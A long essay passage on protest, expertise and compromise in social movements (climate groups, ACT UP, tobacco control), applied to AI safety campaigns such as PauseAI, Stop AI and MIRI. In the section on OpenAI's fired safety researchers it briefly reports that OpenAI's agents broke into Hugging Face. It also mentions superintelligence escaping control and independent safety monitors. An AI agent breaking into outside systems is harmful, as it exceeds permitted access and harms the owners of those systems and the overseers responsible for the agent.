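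After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the comparison predicted. So were comments on left-leaning news sites, but comments on right-leaning sites were less favourable. These patterns did not last. Commenters are not typical readers, but the split between left- and right-leaning sites is consistent with the weak polarization in the Just Stop Oil survey. Such polarization is a bigger concern for a movement that needs votes from both parties than for one that only needs to mobilize its own side.

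Who suffers the disruption also matters. Extinction Rebellion, another British climate group, once stopped trains at rush hour in a mainly working-class area, and videos showed passengers dragging activists off the trains. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), this was probably bad for the group's goals, and perhaps for the British climate movement as a whole, because it made activists look privileged.

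Violence is the most dangerous case, although the experiments don't show this clearly. Participants in the climate experiment read about activists who threw stones at cars and still rated the moderate group higher. But experiments don't expose participants to real injuries or include a response from politicians. Real violence can bring arrests and surveillance for people who had nothing to do with it. The FBI, for example, infiltrated Earth First! after some of its activists turned to sabotage. An attack also gives opponents a strong reason to persuade the public that radicals and moderates are closely connected. Simpson and colleagues expect the positive effect to shrink, and possibly reverse, if opponents succeed.

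Evidence from larger conflicts is mixed. Simpson and colleagues cite work by Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock that found radical flanks neither helped nor harmed nonviolent campaigns overall. Violence therefore doesn't always ruin a movement, but a movement that needs the trust of officials and company staff has a lot to lose from it, and there is no good evidence that it would gain.

### Two camps in the dispute over a pause

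In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to the split between moderates and radicals is the disagreement over whether anyone should build superintelligence. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argues that the field has divided into two camps. The first wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think competition between companies or with China means somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be their own company or country. The second camp thinks nobody should race, because superintelligence could escape control, concentrate power or cause extinction.

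Tegmark says the 2023 statement on extinction hid this difference because people from both camps signed it, including company heads. He invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign the 2025 superintelligence statement, and none did. He says the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those a company must meet before it can sell a medicine.

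People who work inside the companies reply that if advanced AI is coming anyway, it would be more dangerous for every cautious researcher to resign, because the remaining staff would still build it. Some research also requires access to the newest models, which outsiders rarely have. And people who work for a company don't have to favor voluntary rules over laws. Anthropic, for instance, endorsed California's 2025 law on safety plans. Tegmark himself mentions an employee of a leading company who would have signed the superintelligence statement but feared the professional consequences.

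His two camps also leave out people with conditional views. In an informal poll of 39 people on an effective altruist forum, 26 percent wanted to pause AI now in some form, and 21 percent wanted a pause only after a particular event or threshold. Another 31 percent preferred other regulation, 13 percent wanted human-level AI never to be built, and 5 percent wanted a safe American company to speed up. A sample of 39 volunteers can't represent the field, and none of the field's large funders took part. But the poll shows that someone can work at an AI company today and support a pause under conditions they expect to arise.

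The reply from people inside AI companies is weakest where it assumes the race is inevitable. If each company keeps racing because it expects the others to, they all help make that expectation true. An employee can correctly answer that one person quitting changes nothing, but that is also a reason to act together with people outside the companies.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the protests of 2026

PauseAI and Stop AI both campaign against the AI race, but they use different tactics. PauseAI wants a halt until developers can show that more advanced systems are safe, and it forbids its members from breaking the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and police have arrested some of its activists for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. A company executive may see both groups as radical, but the experiments suggest that the public would notice the difference in tactics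 more than the difference between a pause and a ban.

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence, targeting companies rather than governments. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week, told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He thought activists had to come every day and be annoying to pressure a company. Unusually for a protest tactic, a hunger strike can be extreme without disrupting anyone else, and none of the studies above tested one.

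That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both put out statements condemning violence. Given the Austrian evidence, that was the right response, and it would have been right even if they had lost supporters over it. But although nobody attributed the threat to a PauseAI member, PauseAI had to answer for it because of its association with Stop AI.

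Protests became larger and more confrontational in 2026. In July, hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on August 10 before the authorities removed them (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). That Friday, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and wished the company a happy "Rogue Day". *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes this as one stop in a national campaign. The October walkout included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, where protesters also asked Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026).

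The balloons and the occupation are both more disruptive than a march, but they would probably have different effects. The French experiment included an office occupation, which did not improve the public's opinion of the activists. However, occupying a lobbying office inconveniences almost nobody outside the company, unlike blocking a motorway.

A positive radical flank effect also needs an audience that can tell the groups apart, and this may be AI safety's biggest difficulty. Before the motorway protests, 87 percent of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. Few people could name both a moderate and a radical AI safety group. Most will take the first activist they see on the news to represent the whole cause. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where the distinction is clearer.

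Legislators, journalists and company staff are better informed than the public, so the Texas case is probably a closer guide to them than a public survey. A lobbyist for a safety group could tell a senator that she disagrees with the students who occupied the office and then offer a bill on testing. She would need to state her disagreement early, because the industry has the money to publicize a different account. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Leicht's fear that officials will associate reasonable organizations with cranks is most plausible if an opponent like this tells them the two are connected.

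The demand for a pause might also make other measures easier to discuss, as divestment may have done. Some supporters seem to have seen the 2023 pause letter this way. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with people who signed it, none of whom had strong confidence that a pause was realistic, though many sincerely wanted one. If the comparison with divestment holds, the important step is to translate the demand into terms that other institutions already use. Insurers could ask who would pay for a disaster, and legislators already know how drug approval works. A call for a permanent ban on superintelligence may be harder to translate, as Klein's attack on capitalism was.

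### What people inside the companies can and cannot do

Safety staff can influence decisions that no protester would hear about in time. They test models before release, and Transformer credits them with getting companies to set aside significant computing power for alignment research. But they can lose such gains quickly. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on controlling superintelligence, and in 2024 it disbanded the team.

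The limits became more visible on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

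The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

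Without the details, outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. On either account, the episode shows a weakness of working inside a company, which decides what its staff may share and can remove them. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. If it did, the company would lose warnings it needs, and outsiders would lose much of their information about it.

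Working inside AI companies has a second limit, even when everyone acts in good faith. If safety staff persuaded their own company to stop, its competitors could carry on. An industry-wide pause therefore requires government action or an agreement among companies, and one company's employees can't bring about either on their own.

Several company leaders moved some way towards this view in 2026, and by September they had publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei asked the US government for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said such work could go ahead without one. That month, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this shared support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors.

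These statements blur Tegmark's line between the camps and make a pause sound less extreme than it did in 2023. It is much less clear whether protesters influenced them. The statements came during a summer of protests, but the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents also gave executives their own reasons to worry, so the timing fits both explanations. Executives also give up little by supporting a slowdown until it delays a product. A real slowdown would need some way for each company to check on the others. Outside evaluators could do some of that checking, so it is especially relevant that the researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company.

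## Research and protest: the AIDS treatment activists

Safety researchers at an AI company can lose their access in a day. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists in New York started as outsiders and gained access. They protested at government agencies, learned enough science to argue with the officials there, and helped change how the United States tests and approves drugs. Their organization then split, partly over how much of its effort this work deserved.

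ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in March 1987. That month the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. AZT was toxic and its benefits wore off, but patients had no approved alternative. ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee worked to get better drugs to patients sooner.

### How the activists learned the science

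Few of the committee's members had scientific training. In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Epstein (1996) describes how Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, taught the others. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts when he joined, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members. Activists often started with the plan for a single drug trial and worked backwards to learn how the drug acted and who had approved the study.

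AIDS treatment activists acquired what Epstein calls "lay expertise", technical knowledge that earns people without formal credentials a hearing from scientists. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways they won that hearing. They learned the language of medicine, and they persuaded researchers that they spoke for patients. They combined moral and scientific arguments, arguing, for instance, that a trial without women was unfair and a poor guide to how a drug would work in women. They also took sides in debates scientists were already having.

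One such argument was about "clean" data. Many researchers excluded patients who had unusual test results or took other medicines, to make the people in a trial as similar as possible. Some statisticians thought this was often unnecessary. If researchers assign patients to treatments at random, each group should have similar numbers of people who take other medicines, so the comparison is still fair.

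The strict rules also made trials hard to fill. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three eligible. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of one treatment because he had already tried another. Some patients lied to get into trials, and others shared their pills so that nobody would receive only a placebo. The activists could therefore argue to researchers that looser rules would produce more reliable results as well as kinder treatment.

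The treatment activists had advantages that many patients lack. Gay communities already had political organizations and newspapers, and most of the leading activists were well-educated white men. Epstein doesn't think just any group of patients could have done the same.

### From protest to seats on committees

On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about two hundred of them. ACT UP had prepared a 35-page handbook on how the agency approved drugs and what it should do differently. Two weeks later, activists met FDA officials. David Barr, who took part, recalled that they raised only about five of their forty demands, choosing ones that those particular officials could do something about.

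Activists combined research and protest again the following year before a government committee on drug approval. About fifty of them dangled watches to show that time was running out, and the committee's chairman, Louis Lasagna, noticed that the New York group seemed to have read everything he had written.

In June 1989, activists disrupted the opening of the International AIDS Conference in Montreal and handed out ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989). According to POZ (2014), a magazine for people with HIV, the fifteen-page document impressed the researchers there. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, was almost afraid to ask the activists for a copy. She thought they had misunderstood a lot, but she found some of their proposals so sensible that she was surprised nobody had adopted them. She later invited activists to join her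 working group of statisticians.

That June, Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, also endorsed "parallel track", an idea from the New York activists. Patients who could not join a trial would receive a promising drug free while the trial continued. Researchers had feared that nobody would volunteer for a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. The activists replied that people who joined only to get the drug were likely to cheat, and Fauci came to agree.

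A thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in May 1990, and police arrested 82. Beforehand, Peter Staley of ACT UP had suggested having dinner with Fauci to warn him about the protest and reassure him that they could still work together. After about a year of campaigning, and despite objections from many researchers, Fauci opened all meetings of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the network that ran publicly funded trials. He also gave each of 22 community representatives a regular seat on one of its committees.

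The sequence suggests that protest got officials' attention and that expertise let the activists make specific proposals officials could agree to. But the activists also had help from the Heritage Foundation and the Wall Street Journal's editorial page, which favored weaker drug regulation for their own reasons. Patients were also already importing unapproved drugs in quantities the FDA could hardly control.

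### What changed in drug testing and approval

These are the main changes in which the activists had a part.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | The FDA allows imports of unapproved AIDS drugs for personal use | Patients can legally bring in small quantities |
| June 1989 | Fauci endorses parallel track | More patients can get experimental drugs outside trials |
| 1990 | Activists gain seats on the trial network's committees | They help decide which studies receive public money |
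| 1991 | The FDA approves ddI | Patients get a second drug before its trial has shown a clinical benefit |
| 1992 | The FDA issues rules for accelerated approval | Companies can sell drugs for serious diseases on early evidence |
| January 1993 | The government's definition of AIDS widens | More women qualify for a diagnosis and the benefits that depend on it |
| March 1993 | The FDA stops barring women who could become pregnant from early trials | Companies must include women in nearly all applications for new drugs |

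The people in trials changed too. In 1988, 82 percent of new participants in the government's AIDS trials were white, and men outnumbered women by about thirteen to one. By 1994, 56 percent were white and the ratio of men to women was about five to one. Activists can't take credit for all of this change, because the epidemic was also spreading among women and minorities. But the network's director told investigators that he was under political pressure to recruit more widely. Fauci said later that wider access to experimental drugs had not stopped trials from finding volunteers.

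Accelerated approval had a less obvious drawback. It relied on surrogate markers, measurements that are supposed to predict whether a drug will help. For AIDS drugs, the usual marker was the number of T cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The European Concorde trial, reported in 1993, followed about 1,750 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Those who took AZT immediately had higher T-cell counts than those who waited, but 92 percent of them were alive after three years, compared with 93 percent of the others. A drug could evidently improve the marker without helping people live longer.

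### The dispute inside ACT UP

Many members of ACT UP joined for reasons other than drug research. A new drug does little for someone who has no home, doctor or insurance. A Gathering of the Tribes' *Acting Out* (2021), a review of Sarah Schulman's history of ACT UP New York, describes how members organized housing for people with AIDS and won legal needle exchange in the city. It also praises the "tiny" Insurance Committee for its tireless advocacy.

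The official definition of AIDS relied largely on infections seen in gay men, so women with HIV could become very ill without qualifying for a diagnosis or for disability benefits. Officials said they lacked data linking women's symptoms to HIV, but researchers were not collecting it because most trials excluded women who could become pregnant. The Women's Caucus of ACT UP campaigned to change both the definition and the trials. Its demands were as much about treatment research as those of the Treatment and Data Committee, so the dispute was not simply between science and social causes.

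Unequal access to officials made the dispute worse. Maxine Wolfe of the Women's Caucus said that men in ACT UP met government researchers routinely, while women had to stage a sit-in to get one meeting. In December 1990, at the end of a tense conference on women and HIV, three women from the group ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee in a hotel lobby. The men were on their way to a social event with the officials the women had just been fighting.

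Some women then proposed that ACT UP hold no face-to-face meetings with government officials for six months. Members of the Treatment and Data Committee were bewildered, since they had spent years demanding a seat on the committees and had just won it. Six months was also a long time for the many members who had HIV and did not expect to live long.

The critics were sometimes wrong about the science. Members of the Women's Caucus attacked a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical, partly because they thought it put fetuses ahead of women. Several Black women who helped run the study denounced the critics. In 1994 the trial found that AZT cut the proportion of babies born with HIV from more than a quarter to 8 percent. This was one of the most valuable results of the epidemic, though it doesn't answer the complaint that researchers had neglected the women's own health.

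Knowledge became a source of inequality among the activists. Those who had entered a closed profession found it hard to bring others in after them. Epstein cites Gilbert Elbaz, who distinguished ACT UP's "lay expert" activists from its "lay lay" ones. At meetings of the Treatment and Data Committee, a few people talked in acronyms and complained of overwork while twenty or thirty others sat silently at the back.

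### The Treatment Action Group leaves

A dozen members of the committee left in January 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's *Annals of Crisis* says they wanted to concentrate on treatment and research, and that infighting was getting in the way. The Marxists Internet Archive's *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, a left-wing account from the period, describes the founders as wealthy and influential members who set up an invitation-only group. The accounts are compatible, since a small group that chooses its own members can concentrate more easily.

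TAG continued to protest. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* records that five days after the split became public, eight members chained themselves to trucks at a drug company in Massachusetts over the price of a treatment for an eye infection. But the group's most important early work was a report, for which Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves read every AIDS grant the NIH had made. They proposed a more coherent programme with more basic research. Senator Ted Kennedy used the report as the basis for legislation, passed in 1993, that strengthened the NIH's Office of AIDS Research.

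The wider movement continued without TAG's founders. Women's groups won the new definition of AIDS a year after the split, though they had begun that campaign well before it. In 1999, ACT UP members disrupted Vice President Al Gore's campaign events because the US government was pressing South Africa not to make or import cheaper AIDS drugs. The government dropped that pressure later that year. This victory for access to treatment came from the kind of confrontation that TAG by then used less.

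### The argument over protease inhibitors

The treatment activists were soon divided. In 1994 Hoffmann-La Roche wanted accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. The company's main evidence was a 24-week trial with 302 patients. A co-founder of TAG wrote in POZ that the trial was too small and short to show any difference in illness or survival. The company planned to seek approval of a three-drug combination based on only 99 of these patients.

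TAG asked the FDA not to invite an application yet. It wanted a "large, simple trial" of perhaps 5,000 patients to find out whether adding a protease inhibitor to ordinary treatment delayed AIDS or death. Gonsalves told POZ that nobody could say when patients should start, switch or stop taking AZT and similar drugs, even after years of use.

An earlier Roche drug, ddC, had made the Treatment Action Group (TAG) suspicious. The FDA approved it in 1992 for use with AZT, and Roche promised follow-up studies. According to TAG's *Access Versus Answers*, Roche never did them, and a 1993 trial did not show that the combination worked better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT. People who had fought for faster approval now feared they had helped companies sell drugs that did little.

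Other activists thought TAG was about to take away a right they had just won. More than forty groups gave their views at an FDA meeting in September 1994, and some from the Midwest and South said that activists in New York and San Francisco did not speak for them. Brenda Lein, by then at Project Inform in San Francisco, said she took hotline calls from people who wanted access, while the New Yorkers talked to each other. TAG's members replied that many of them had HIV too, and they wanted "access and answers".

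The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. Harrington (1995) lists the conditions on which TAG would support accelerated approval of a protease inhibitor. Trials that measured illness or survival had to be well under way, tests of T cells and of the amount of virus in the blood had to look favourable, and the drug had to be acceptably safe. The company also had to supply it to patients outside the trials. The two sides still disagreed about how much evidence to demand before a drug went on sale, when either delay or a useless drug could lead to deaths.

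The FDA kept accelerated approval and approved the protease inhibitor saquinavir in December 1995. Two stronger protease inhibitors followed within months. In a 1,090-patient trial of one of them, ritonavir, 4.8 percent of patients on the drug died, compared with 8.4 percent of those on a placebo. Doctors began combining protease inhibitors with older drugs, and the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

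The evidence partly supports both sides. The body absorbed the first version of saquinavir poorly, so TAG was right to doubt that drug. The ritonavir trial also showed that a company could measure survival without years of delay. But the amount of virus in the blood turned out to be a much better marker than T-cell counts, and if the FDA had required a trial of thousands of patients for every new drug, some people would probably have died waiting for the good ones.

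### Whether the split helped

Historians and participants disagree about how the split affected AIDS activism. Epstein reports that Schulman and others thought the decline of direct action had ended effective treatment activism. Harrington answered that it would have been stupid to hold a large demonstration when a few phone calls could get the same result.

Epstein's own view lies between these. The treatment activists had real influence on research, and he rejects the idea that officials simply co-opted them. But he thinks they became less accountable to the wider movement and found it harder to recruit because newcomers had so much to learn. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17 and later TAG, told him that ignorance had once helped, because people who don't know what is impossible sometimes achieve it. She said that as the activists learned more, they were able to ask for less.

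The dates give Schulman's side some support. Parallel track and the committee seats came while protesters and experts still belonged to one organization, and the FDA had largely worked out accelerated approval by the time TAG left. Private lobbying may also work best when officials remember large protests outside their offices. But progress slowed after 1992 mainly because the next drugs failed, which no form of organization could have prevented. ACT UP had also lost many members to illness, death and exhaustion. The split probably helped a small group do better work on research policy but weakened its connection to the people it spoke for. There is no good evidence that the split sped up or delayed the arrival of effective drugs.

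### What the AIDS case leaves out

People in AI safety who want to combine research with protest have good reason to study ACT UP, but it had three advantages that they mostly lack.

Researchers needed the people ACT UP represented. A drug trial fails if patients refuse to enrol or don't take their pills, so anyone who could say what patients would accept had bargaining power. An AI company doesn't need campaigners' cooperation to train a model. Some safety researchers have hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they don't want to support OpenAI, but losing their subscriptions would barely affect the company. Its technical staff have more leverage, because it can't easily replace them all at once.

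Drug trials also gave fairly quick answers. Concorde took years, but it showed that a popular treatment strategy had failed. AI safety has many equivalents of the T-cell count, such as a model's score on an honesty test, but no equivalent of Concorde's count of surviving patients. If good test scores turn out to be a poor guide to how a much more capable system behaves, researchers may discover this too late to change course.

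Finally, activists, scientists and drug companies all wanted drugs that worked. They fought over prices, delays and evidence, but companies could profit from selling the effective drugs that ACT UP most wanted. An AI company that agreed to a pause would have to delay or give up a product. ACT UP's success is therefore better evidence for campaigns that ask AI companies to test their systems properly than for campaigns that ask them to stop developing them.

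### MIRI's turn to public communication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved in the opposite direction from ACT UP, as its staff began as technical specialists and later turned to the public. For most of its history, the institute did mathematical research on how to make AI systems that are smarter than humans pursue their designers' goals. In 2020 it reported little progress on the research directions it had started in 2017 and had been most hopeful about.

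In January 2024, MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy, communications and research, in that order. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. In 2023, it had also found the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger than it had expected. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The institute still does research, but much of it concerns how governments could write and enforce such an agreement.

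In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, and so can't reliably control what the systems end up wanting. They think a superintelligence built this way would probably want something incompatible with human survival and be able to get it, and they conclude that governments should stop anyone from building one. The book became a New York Times bestseller, which suggests that MIRI can reach a large audience but isn't yet evidence that it can change government policy.

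Many technical researchers think this gives up too early. They point out that experts have often called a problem hopeless shortly before someone solved it, and that nobody knows how hard alignment is compared with making AI more capable. They also worry about how campaigning affects a research community, since people who have argued publicly that a problem is nearly impossible may start to dismiss promising work on it. Some environmentalists, for example, oppose carbon capture because it might make people feel better without solving the real problem. Some people who argue this work at AI companies and have a stake in the answer, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

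The AIDS activists are some evidence against the worry about campaigning. They became more scientific over time, and several who had condemned placebos came to accept that some trials need them. But they spent much of their time arguing with statisticians about details. Someone who campaigns only through books and interviews may never meet an opponent who can correct them.

The AIDS case is less useful for deciding whether a talented researcher should leave the laboratory. ACT UP's members were mostly not scientists, so medicine lost very little research when they took up activism. Chemists at drug companies developed the protease inhibitors, and it would have been a disaster if they had all left to protest. TAG also responded to failure differently from MIRI, asking for more basic research when the drugs of the early 1990s disappointed. But no agreement could have stopped the virus, whereas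 people decide whether to build more capable AI, so a halt is at least a possible alternative to faster research.

The choice depends mostly on how much time there is. If alignment research needs twenty years and superintelligence is five years away, one more researcher will achieve little unless someone also delays superintelligence. If the research could succeed within five years, moving good researchers into campaigning could be a serious mistake. MIRI's decision is easier to defend than a general rule, because the institute had lost confidence in its research and had an unusually well-known writer in Yudkowsky. A researcher whose experiments are going well and who dislikes public speaking has little reason to follow MIRI's example.

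### Whether protest and expertise help each other in AI

Expertise has helped the campaigners. Journalists and legislators take talk of extinction more seriously because scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have signed statements about it, and protesters can cite those names.

There is much less evidence of protest helping the experts. PauseAI says that at a conference in February 2026, a member of the European Parliament agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Her request fits the theory that politicians need public support before they act on expert advice. But this is one conversation, reported by an organization that raises money to build that support, and a politician may also ask for public support to avoid acting without openly refusing.

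One difference is the division of labour. In ACT UP, Harrington and his colleagues could help organize a protest and then explain its demands to a statistician. In AI safety, the protesters and the people who could negotiate technical details mostly belong to different organizations. PauseAI leaves most of the technical preparation for a treaty to policy groups and experts, and it argues that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. ACT UP avoided that problem by using slogans at protests and bringing a short list of specific requests to the meeting afterwards.

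AI campaigners could try the same thing with OpenAI's promise to let in independent safety monitors. Protesters outside its offices could demand that the company keep its word, while a few people who understand testing explain which systems the monitors need to see, when, and what they should be free to publish. Supporters of a pause and people who work at AI companies could both back that demand, and it would be clear within a few months whether the company had met it.

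## Compromise with industry: tobacco control and the 2010 climate bill

A company that lets in outside safety monitors may want something in return, such as protection from stricter laws. Such offers can divide people who had agreed on almost everything. American tobacco companies made the anti-smoking movement an offer like this in 1997, and ten years later several large environmental groups pursued a climate law mainly by bargaining with industry. Congress passed neither deal. AI safety groups faced a similar choice in October 2026, when Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

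### How an offer divides a movement

People who want total victory and people who would settle for half can campaign together for years as long as nobody offers them a compromise. Once somebody does, they have to choose whether to accept it. The loose freeze resolution of 1983 required little of its opponents, but a serious offer includes things the movement badly wants.

Negotiators tend to compare an offer with the present, while people outside the talks tend to compare it with what the movement could win by fighting on. Negotiators have seen what the other side refuses to give, and they can estimate how many people the agreed measures would help next year. Outsiders also suspect that the industry understands the loopholes better than the negotiators do. Both comparisons can mislead, because current conditions will change and a better deal may never come.

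Outsiders often also object that nobody chose the negotiators. Negotiators without a mandate can still get a good deal, but activists who feel excluded will judge the terms less generously, and a movement that rejects its negotiators can't deliver its side of the bargain.

### What the tobacco companies offered

In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and about forty states had done the same by mid-1997. Leaked documents showed that the companies had long known nicotine was addictive. The FDA, under David Kessler, had claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. The companies had almost never paid damages to a smoker, but they could not be sure of winning against forty states.

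The tobacco companies began talks with state attorneys general and private lawyers in April 1997. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids was the only representative of the public health groups. He believed the states would negotiate with or without him and that he could improve the result. Many of his colleagues learned about the talks from the news and were furious. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a veteran of the anti-smoking movement, knew both Myers and his critics. His account in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) is sympathetic to Myers.

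The negotiators announced a deal on June 20. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up billboards and cartoon characters, and accept FDA regulation. They would also pay penalties if smoking among minors did not fall by 30 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. In return, they wanted protection from lawsuits. The deal would settle the states' cases, bar class actions and punitive damages for past conduct, and cap the companies' damages payments at $5 billion a year.

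The deal needed a new law because only Congress could take away people's right to sue. The movement needed the companies to agree to some of the advertising limits, because the US Constitution protects commercial speech and courts might strike down limits that a legislature imposed.

### The movement divides

The American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association were willing to work from the deal. They formed a coalition called ENACT with Myers's group and others, which wanted a strong federal law and would consider some limits on liability to get one. The American Lung Association and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights rejected any legal protection for the companies. Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who had helped publish the leaked documents, also rejected it. He thought the industry was strongest in Congress and weakest in courtrooms and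 city councils, so the movement had no reason to shift the fight to Congress.

Kessler and the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop led a committee of health groups that examined the terms and objected most to the limits on the FDA. The agency could not have banned nicotine for twelve years and would have had to show that changes to cigarettes wouldn't create a large black market. That summer Congress also passed a tax law with a hidden clause that would have let the companies subtract $50 billion from their payments. Congress repealed the clause within weeks, but the episode made the critics' distrust look reasonable. In September President Clinton asked for higher cigarette prices and full FDA authority instead of endorsing the deal.

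### The Senate bill of 1998

Senator John McCain's bill was much tougher. It would have cost the companies $516 billion over 25 years and added $1.10 to the price of a pack. It dropped the ban on class actions but kept a yearly limit on damages, which rose from $6.5 billion to $8 billion as the bill moved forward. A Senate committee approved it 19 to 1 on April 1, 1998.

A week later the companies withdrew their support. They then spent about $40 million on advertisements calling the bill a tax increase. In May senators removed the limit on damages, which delighted the groups that opposed any protection. Other senators attached tax cuts and anti-drug programmes. On June 17, supporters won 57 votes to end debate but needed 60, and the bill died.

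The companies had already left when opponents of legal protection voted to remove the limit, but the vote took away the companies' main reason to come back. It also left the bill's supporters fighting the whole industry over a bill with many unrelated additions.

### What the movement got later

In November 1998 the companies settled with the 46 states that still had claims. The table compares that settlement with the two failed proposals and with the federal tobacco law of 2009.

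| | June 1997 deal | 1998 Senate bill | November 1998 state settlement | 2009 federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion, plus about $40 billion for four states that settled earlier | Fees to fund regulation |
| FDA authority | Yes, with tight limits on nicotine rules | Yes | None | Yes, but the FDA can't ban cigarettes or remove all nicotine |
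| Penalties if youth smoking stays high | Yes | Yes, larger | None | None |
| Legal protection for companies | No class actions or punitive damages for past conduct, and a yearly limit on damages | A yearly limit on damages, which senators removed | Only from the states' claims | None |

The state settlement banned billboards and cartoon characters, closed the industry's lobbying institute and paid for a large campaign against youth smoking. But the states could spend their money on anything, and they spent most of it on things other than tobacco control. The payments also depended on cigarette sales. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion in 2003, dozens of states asked the courts not to require a bond so large that it might bankrupt the company. The historian Allan Brandt considered the settlement a victory for the industry.

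The fight over FDA authority took another decade. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress had never given the agency power over cigarettes, so the movement had to return to Congress. Myers's group negotiated with Philip Morris over the bill that became the 2009 law, while other tobacco companies complained that it would protect Philip Morris's market lead. Some anti-smoking campaigners opposed that compromise too.

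### Did the split cost the movement a better deal?

Pertschuk thinks the movement wasted a historic opportunity, and that the greatest loss was McCain's bill rather than the June deal. The bill's price increase alone makes this plausible. Economists usually estimate that a 10 percent rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4 percent, so an extra $1.10 on a pack that cost about two dollars might have reduced consumption by around a fifth. The companies raised prices by 45 cents after the state settlement, which by the same estimate would reduce consumption by about a tenth. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so even a few years' delay mattered.

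It is less clear that a united movement could have passed the bill. Supporters were only three votes short, but the companies would still have advertised against it and Republican leaders would still have opposed it. The companies had also shown that they would support a deal only while its terms suited them. Even if health groups had endorsed the June deal unchanged, Congress could have weakened it.

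Refusal also had some benefits. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, opposed the June deal and took his case to trial. The state settled in May 1998 for about $6 billion and the release of tens of millions of pages of company documents, which researchers still use. In a Florida class action that the June deal would have ended, a jury awarded smokers $145 billion in 2000. Higher courts threw out the award, but in 2006 the state's supreme court let thousands of individual smokers use the jury's findings in their own cases.

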